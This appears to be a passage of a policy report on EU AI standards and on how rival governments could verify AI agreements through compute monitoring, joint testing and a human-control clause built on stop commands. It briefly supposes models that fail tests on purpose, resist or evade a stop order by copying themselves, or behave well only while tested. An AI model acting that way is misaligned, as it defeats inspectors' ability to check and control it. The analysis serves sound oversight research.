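The European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that delayed standards could skip the final vote if the result of the enquiry, the earlier round of voting and comments, was positive. Comments from that round will have to wait for the next version. This saves time, but companies may have to follow a first version with flaws that national experts have already pointed out.

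The first result is EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its use as a harmonised standard to 14 October. A week later it was still the only harmonised standard for the Act. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents, including a standard on the skills a professional AI ethicist should have, and 35 in development.

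Standards expert Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes EN 18286 as "home-grown" and explains that it supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system. "Quality" in this standard means compliance, whereas ISO 9001, the best-known quality standard, focuses on satisfying customers. This makes EN 18286 more useful than ISO/IEC 42001 for showing compliance with the Act. But it is still a management standard, and following it doesn't prove that the hiring software treats women fairly.

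The drafts that deal more directly with the product are less advanced. Three of them went out for enquiry in May 2026:

- **Risk management:** CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the draft most relevant to Article 9.
- **Cybersecurity:** CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* promises objective criteria for deciding whether a measure deals adequately with a vulnerability. Its planned publication date is January 2027.
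- **Trustworthiness framework, part 1:** CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* covers subjects such as logging, and its planned date is 30 May 2027.

EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to harmonised status. If the trustworthiness framework takes as long, it will be ready around the end of August 2027, leaving developers of hiring software about three months before the high-risk rules apply to them. The Commission hadn't requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points companies to the Code of Practice instead.

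There is also a dispute about who writes these standards. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, called on the Commission to make the process more open. It was responding to a group's complaint about the standards bodies' transparency rules and the range of experts in JTC 21. The complaint matters because experts on a technical committee may end up deciding much of what words such as "acceptable" and "appropriate" mean in practice, and a large company can spare staff for years of meetings more easily than a group representing job applicants can.

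### Where agreement on robustness stops

ISO/IEC 22989 defines robustness, roughly, as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances. Suppose an international standard requires laboratories to test a triage model's robustness on 1,000 notes written by nurses about real emergencies, first as written and then with two typing errors added to each. If the model recognises 940 of the emergencies from the original notes and 900 from the altered ones, laboratories in Beijing, Berlin, Moscow and Washington that use the same notes should all report 94% and 90%.

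With shared testing standards, a hospital could compare models from different countries without repeating every test, and a developer could prepare one report for all four markets. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, is already writing a series of standards on testing AI systems.

But somebody still has to decide whether 90% is good enough. Taken literally, "any circumstances" allows no drop, so hardly any model would pass. TR 24028 sets no levels, and Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness. A well-staffed hospital might reject a model that misses 40 more emergencies per 1,000 because of typing errors, while a rural clinic with no doctor at night might reasonably accept it.

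International standards sometimes contain pass marks. Standards for protective helmets, for instance, limit the force that may reach the head. People everywhere want a helmet to do the same thing, and a committee could probably agree on a pass mark for a similarly narrow use of AI, such as finding tumours on a particular kind of scan. Agreeing on one for a chatbot is much harder because governments want different results from it.

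Suppose a laboratory asks a chatbot about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square in 100 different wordings, and the chatbot refuses 98 times and answers accurately twice. A Chinese provider that had listed the subject among the questions its model should refuse would record a score of 98%, above China's 95% pass mark. An evaluator checking for accurate answers would record 2%. Both scores would come from the same prompts, procedure and responses. To resolve the difference, a standard would have to specify the correct response, and the four governments would not agree on one.

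The four powers would also have to agree on who runs the test. SC 42 has published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit AI management systems. The standard can help a government judge whether a foreign auditor is competent, but it can't force the government to admit that auditor or accept its certificate. An American developer would be very unlikely to give a Russian state institute the unlimited access that Russia's draft rules require, however good the institute's procedures were.

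### What the political texts add

Governments have also tried to agree on principles, and the list of supporters changes considerably from one text to the next:

| Text | China | EU | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles (2019) | Through the G20 | Yes | Through the G20 | Yes |
| UN resolution (March 2024) | Co-sponsor | Many members co-sponsored | Joined the consensus | Lead sponsor |
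| China's Initiative (2023) | Author | No | Welcomed it | No |
| BRICS statement (July 2025) | Yes | Not a member | Yes | Not a member |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | No | Three members signed | No | No |

The OECD principles call for trustworthy AI that respects human rights and "democratic values". China and Russia don't belong to the OECD, but they accepted a G20 version that kept those words a month after the OECD adopted the principles. China later required chatbots to uphold core socialist values, and Russia is preparing its own values test, so the G20 text evidently didn't commit them to much.

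The **UN resolution**, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote, supports "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and covers only non-military systems. Its Chinese title uses the ambiguous *anquan* for "safe" and a word meaning "reliable" for "secure", so Chinese readers see no separate reference to protection against attackers. Digital Watch's *Global AI governance and emerging regulatory approaches* notes that the UN's Global Digital Compact, also from 2024, uses the same English phrase.

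China's Global AI Governance Initiative puts more weight on sovereignty and on every country's right to develop AI. Russia welcomed it in a joint statement with China in May 2024. China's Action Plan of July 2025 calls for cooperation on standards through bodies including ISO and IEC, so Beijing doesn't dismiss their technical committees as a Western project. The BRICS statement from the same month, which China and Russia both backed, calls for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and defends countries' right to regulate AI under their own laws.

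Washington has become less interested in such texts since it sponsored the UN resolution. In September 2025, a White House adviser told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised global governance of AI. American experts can still work in SC 42, whose standards are voluntary.

Of these texts, the Paris Call is the most specific about advanced AI. It calls for common evaluation methods, reports of serious incidents and mechanisms for shutting models down, and it names loss of control as a risk. It never uses the word "trustworthy". The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six countries, including the EU members Finland, France and the Netherlands. A day later, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. *AI firms sign Macron's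 Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States didn't sign.

The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. Each country can therefore set its own safety thresholds, and Stanciuc points out that the declaration contains no shared risk limits. Its official versions also differ on verification. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list it among the areas where participants agreed that immediate results were needed, but the Canadian text omits it, perhaps only because it reproduces an earlier draft.

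## What do the differences mean for agreements that must be verified?

Rival governments can make a binding agreement on AI without sharing a definition of trustworthy AI, as long as they agree on what to measure. They also need verification, which *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes as confirming whether parties comply with the rules they accepted. A government can't order a rival state to open its files, as it can a company at home.

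### What a checkable agreement needs

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, although they disagreed about nearly everything else. Their Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had four parts that any verifiable agreement needs:

- **A defined object:** ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.
- **An observable quantity or test:** the number of missiles left, which had to fall to zero.
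- **Access for the checker:** inspectors from each side visited the other's bases and watched it destroy missiles.
- **A response to a breach:** a joint commission heard complaints, and either side could withdraw with six months' notice.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, credits new ways of verifying missiles with helping to make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. The treaty ended in a dispute over whether a Russian missile fell under its ban. The United States accused Russia of deploying a missile that flew too far, and Russia replied that its range was only 480 kilometres. The treaty's inspections had stopped in 2001, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

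An AI agreement could have the same four parts. Suppose China and the United States want to stop models from explaining how to make nerve agents. China might object to the instructions because they are illegal content, and the United States because they could help terrorists. The two countries could still agree on 500 test questions and a maximum number of useful answers, because neither has to accept the other's reason for objecting.

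### What American and Chinese documents share

The nerve agent example resembles a real difference. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that a Chinese safety benchmark from the think tank CAICT put hazardous chemicals in the same category as gambling and pornography. Biden's executive order on AI treated such chemicals as a weapons risk and called for assessing how much AI adds to what people could already do.

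The researchers compared 44 government and company documents, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American, in the original languages. They read each one line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or type of governance they covered. Two researchers then independently graded the overlap on each topic and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
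| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Poor robustness; bias; unexplainable systems; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot projects |

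The grades are judgments, and the team didn't formally measure how consistently its members labelled passages. The documents are also old. The team collected them in April 2024, and the American side relies heavily on Biden's order, which has since been revoked. China's 2025 framework has more on weapons and loss of control than the Chinese texts in the study, so the overlap on dangerous capabilities may be larger now.

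Strong overlap doesn't make a topic suitable for a treaty. For example, both governments favour consulting experts, but neither needs inspectors to check that the other does it. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that standards bodies discuss reliability and robustness, as matters of commercial product safety, and that governments discuss dangerous capabilities with each other. That seems right, because an unreliable Chinese chatbot mostly harms its users, while a Chinese model that helps terrorists make a nerve agent could harm Americans who have never used it.

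### Which properties could rivals check?

The properties that the four governments want from AI differ greatly in how well a rival could verify them. From easiest to hardest, a reasonable order is:

| Property | Prospects | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Good, after several years of work | Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity |
| Dangerous capabilities | Fairly good, with a secure place to test | Both sides can use the same questions, though a model may fail them on purpose |
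| Robustness and reliability | Fair, but rarely worth a treaty | Scores are easy to compare, but the acceptable level depends on the use |
| Human control of advanced models | Partial | Inspectors can watch a model stop, but can't prove that it always will |
| Human control of weapons | Poor | Armies won't show rivals their software, and can change it after an inspection |
| Fairness | Poor | Countries disagree about which groups and results to compare, and the data is personal |
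| Values and permitted content | Very poor | The same answer can pass in one country and fail in another |

Weapons rank low because outsiders can't see enough to check compliance, even if everyone wants a human in charge. Fairness and values rank low mainly because governments don't agree on the rule. If they did, checking compliance might be feasible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, includes norms such as truthfulness and individual rights among the rules that its methods could cover, if negotiators can express them as requirements for training data or filters.

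Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't yet verify rules on even the best candidate, data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. They rate the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and "limited" after the same effort. By contrast, states could already verify that they were pooling resources for a shared project, and could share knowledge about AI risks if they accepted that the recipient might misuse it.

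Computing power is also only a rough guide to danger. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and the agreement would cover more and more ordinary companies.

### How the checking would work

According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier has to confirm both that a country's declared computing was what the country said it was and that the country did no large-scale computing it didn't declare. A country that cheats will choose whichever violation is easier to hide. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time but a secret data centre only 30% of the time, the country would build the secret data centre, and the system as a whole would have only a 30% chance of catching it. Adding another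 independent method that also finds 30% of secret data centres would raise the chance of detection to 51%.

**Monitoring chips.** AI chips could keep secure records of what they compute, which would give inspectors the clearest view. But the verifier has to trust the chip's maker. China has already questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors, and the United States would be very unlikely to trust a chip from Huawei. Countries might also have to replace many existing chips.

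**Monitoring data centres from outside the chips.** Network taps could copy the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. Engineers could add some of these devices to existing data centres. Suppose a centre has 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 58 days. If the power readings show 58 days of heavy work but the declared jobs account for only 40, the missing 18 days amount to about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The developer might have an innocent explanation, such as inefficient code. Estimating how much work a power reading represents is also an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

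**Inspecting sites.** Satellites and electricity records can help locate a large data centre, but they reveal little about what it computes. Inspectors on site can count chips, check seals and interview staff. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) groups ten methods by how much cooperation they need. Some, such as satellite imagery, need almost none, some need the suspected country's permission to enter, and others need rules about the chips themselves. A country that has something to hide will refuse permission, so the agreement should treat refusal itself as a breach.

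**Testing models jointly.** The model's owner fears that the inspectors will steal the model, and the inspectors fear that the owner will copy the test questions and train the model to pass. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified, where software runs the test and releases only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) similarly calls for methods that are both trusted and confidential. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN brief calls for independent checks on how developers trained a model, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly. The verifier would also have to confirm that the tested model is the one the developer then uses. The model might also deliberately do badly on the test, which a secure data centre can't prevent.

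**Relying on people.** Governments could start with whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying, which need little new technology. The value of these methods depends heavily on how many people know the secret. If 200 people know about an illegal training run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is about an 87% chance that someone will. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. Real employees' decisions are less independent, since a government would pick loyal people and could threaten their families.

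These methods work much better for large training runs than for small ones. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Harack and colleagues assume, more pessimistically, that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres without losing much efficiency. If they are right, inspectors will have to cover those centres too, and verification will be considerably more expensive and intrusive.

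Someone also has to act on the findings. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, mainly responds to suspected breaches by reporting them to the UN Security Council. China, Russia and the United States can each veto action there. An AI agency with the same arrangement could embarrass any of them but couldn't punish them, so the other parties would need a response of their own, such as resuming the activity the agreement restricted.

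### One clause, four ways to comply

Consider a treaty clause that says "advanced AI shall remain under human control". Its wording is realistic. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control", as Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, reports. All four governments could sign the clause and claim to be complying already:

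| | What it could take the clause to mean | What it could cite |
|---|---|---|
| China | People keep the final decision, under the Party's authority | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 |
| EU | People can direct, modify and shut down a model | The Code of Practice |
| Russia | A Russian company controls the model, and a person sets its objectives | Law 243-FZ |
| United States | An operator can switch the system off | NIST's framework and voluntary testing |

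Russia would find it easiest to argue that its models are under human control. Its law defines a large model as one that works towards objectives set by a human, so Russia could argue that any model the law covers is under human control by definition. China and the EU could still disagree about whether a model that refused to identify peaceful protesters was under control.

A testable version might read:

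1. The agreement covers every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.
2. Before putting such a model into use, the developer lets a joint team test it in a data centre that the parties have verified.
3. The team gives the model 600 tasks from a secret set and orders it to stop during each one. It must stop within 60 seconds every time, without copying itself or interfering with the stop command.
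4. A developer whose model fails can't use it until it passes. If a government refuses a test, the others may suspend their own obligations.

This version specifies what is tested, how it is tested, what access inspectors get and how the parties respond to the result. A government could no longer comply by pointing to a policy document, and Chinese and American inspectors who watched the same test should record the same result.

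However, the test covers much less than the original promise. If a model passes all 600 trials, the inspectors can be about 95% confident that it resists fewer than 1 in 200 similar orders. But a model that resisted 1 order in 1,000 would still have a 55% chance of passing, and one that recognised the test might behave well only until it ended. The clause no longer covers smaller models, and an army would almost certainly demand an exemption for its own models. If a developer released the model's weights after the test, anyone could change the model.

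The redraft also doesn't specify who gives the orders. A model that obediently helped the police round up protesters would pass. Europeans might find that hard to accept, but China and Russia would never sign a clause that ruled out such help. This omission is probably worth accepting, since the original clause wouldn't protect the protesters either.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

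China and the United States are talking about AI again, but haven't agreed on anything that inspectors could check. Their first official dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, had modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting "a mismatch" because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing AI risks. Later in 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

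In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue. Before the next round, the consultant Paul Triolo expected negotiators to begin with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). At their White House summit in September 2026, the leaders set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side had explained which incidents would justify using the channel.

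The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both governments had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese government's text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference hardly matters for a telephone line, but it would matter in a treaty, where lawyers might argue about whether a particular model was "super intelligence".

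Expectations rose a little in November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that AI shouldn't launch "major military actions" autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But neither government has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The pledge doesn't define a major action or give either side a way to check the other's compliance. For example, a human would be involved if a general approved an AI's list of 300 targets in one minute, even though that allows only a fifth of a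 second per target.

The pledge may still be useful, because an officer who ignores it would be defying a president's public promise. The incident channel needs less verification than a limit on models would. Each side has its own reason to warn the other that an escaped AI agent isn't a deliberate attack, though it might keep quiet about an embarrassing accident that nobody else had noticed.

China and the United States would both need stronger institutions to go further. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to test models and set thresholds, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's system for evaluating the most advanced risks lagged behind the American one, but the American testing center has a small budget and no permanent leader. Chinese inspectors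 might reasonably question whether it could report an American company's failure without first asking the White House.

### Russia and the United Nations

Russia isn't part of the bilateral dialogue, and its position is clearer on weapons and the UN's role than on testing advanced models. It and the other BRICS countries have supported a central role for the UN in AI governance. But it has long resisted new binding rules on autonomous weapons, and in December 2024 it was one of three countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution on them that 166 supported. In 2023 it also suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. A limit on very large training runs would probably affect Russia little at present, since its developers are well behind the leading ones, but it would find inspectors in its military data centres much harder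 to accept.

On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework within a year to manage AI risks, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

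If Harack and colleagues' estimate is even roughly right, a year is enough to write a framework but not to build most of the systems needed to verify compliance with it. The United States has also rejected centralised global governance of AI. By late 2027 the UN could realistically have a shared definition of a serious incident, a reporting procedure and perhaps a few common tests. These would be modest gains, but a later treaty would need all of them.

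### Do differing values rule out an agreement?

A pessimist could argue that governments with such different values will never agree on which risks matter, and wouldn't believe each other's promises if they did. China might see a test for harmful persuasion as an attack on its propaganda, and Americans might see a Chinese test for social stability as censorship.

Arms controllers reply that distrust is the reason for verification. Close allies rarely demand to inspect each other's missiles. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant named Edelman says the US–China dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than trust. Scott Singer told ThePrint that Chinese officials had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, so Beijing might have its own reasons to want inspections.

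The reply is right about values but too optimistic about distrust, because distrust also gives governments a reason to keep inspectors out. A network tap that could show that an American company is being honest might also help China steal its model. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the main obstacles are political, not technical, and that official talks need a minimum of mutual confidence. Xiao recommends avoiding new sanctions just before a meeting, which may be good advice but also suits China, the main target of the sanctions. The Commerce Department tightened access to advanced chips in the same week that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

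The technical obstacles are also larger than Xiao suggests, at least for binding limits. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the chip and data-centre methods until researchers make substantial progress. Governments can fund that research without trusting one another or agreeing on values. It would be a good investment even for a government that expects the talks to fail, because an AI disaster could make both sides want a treaty quickly, and they would then need tools that already worked.
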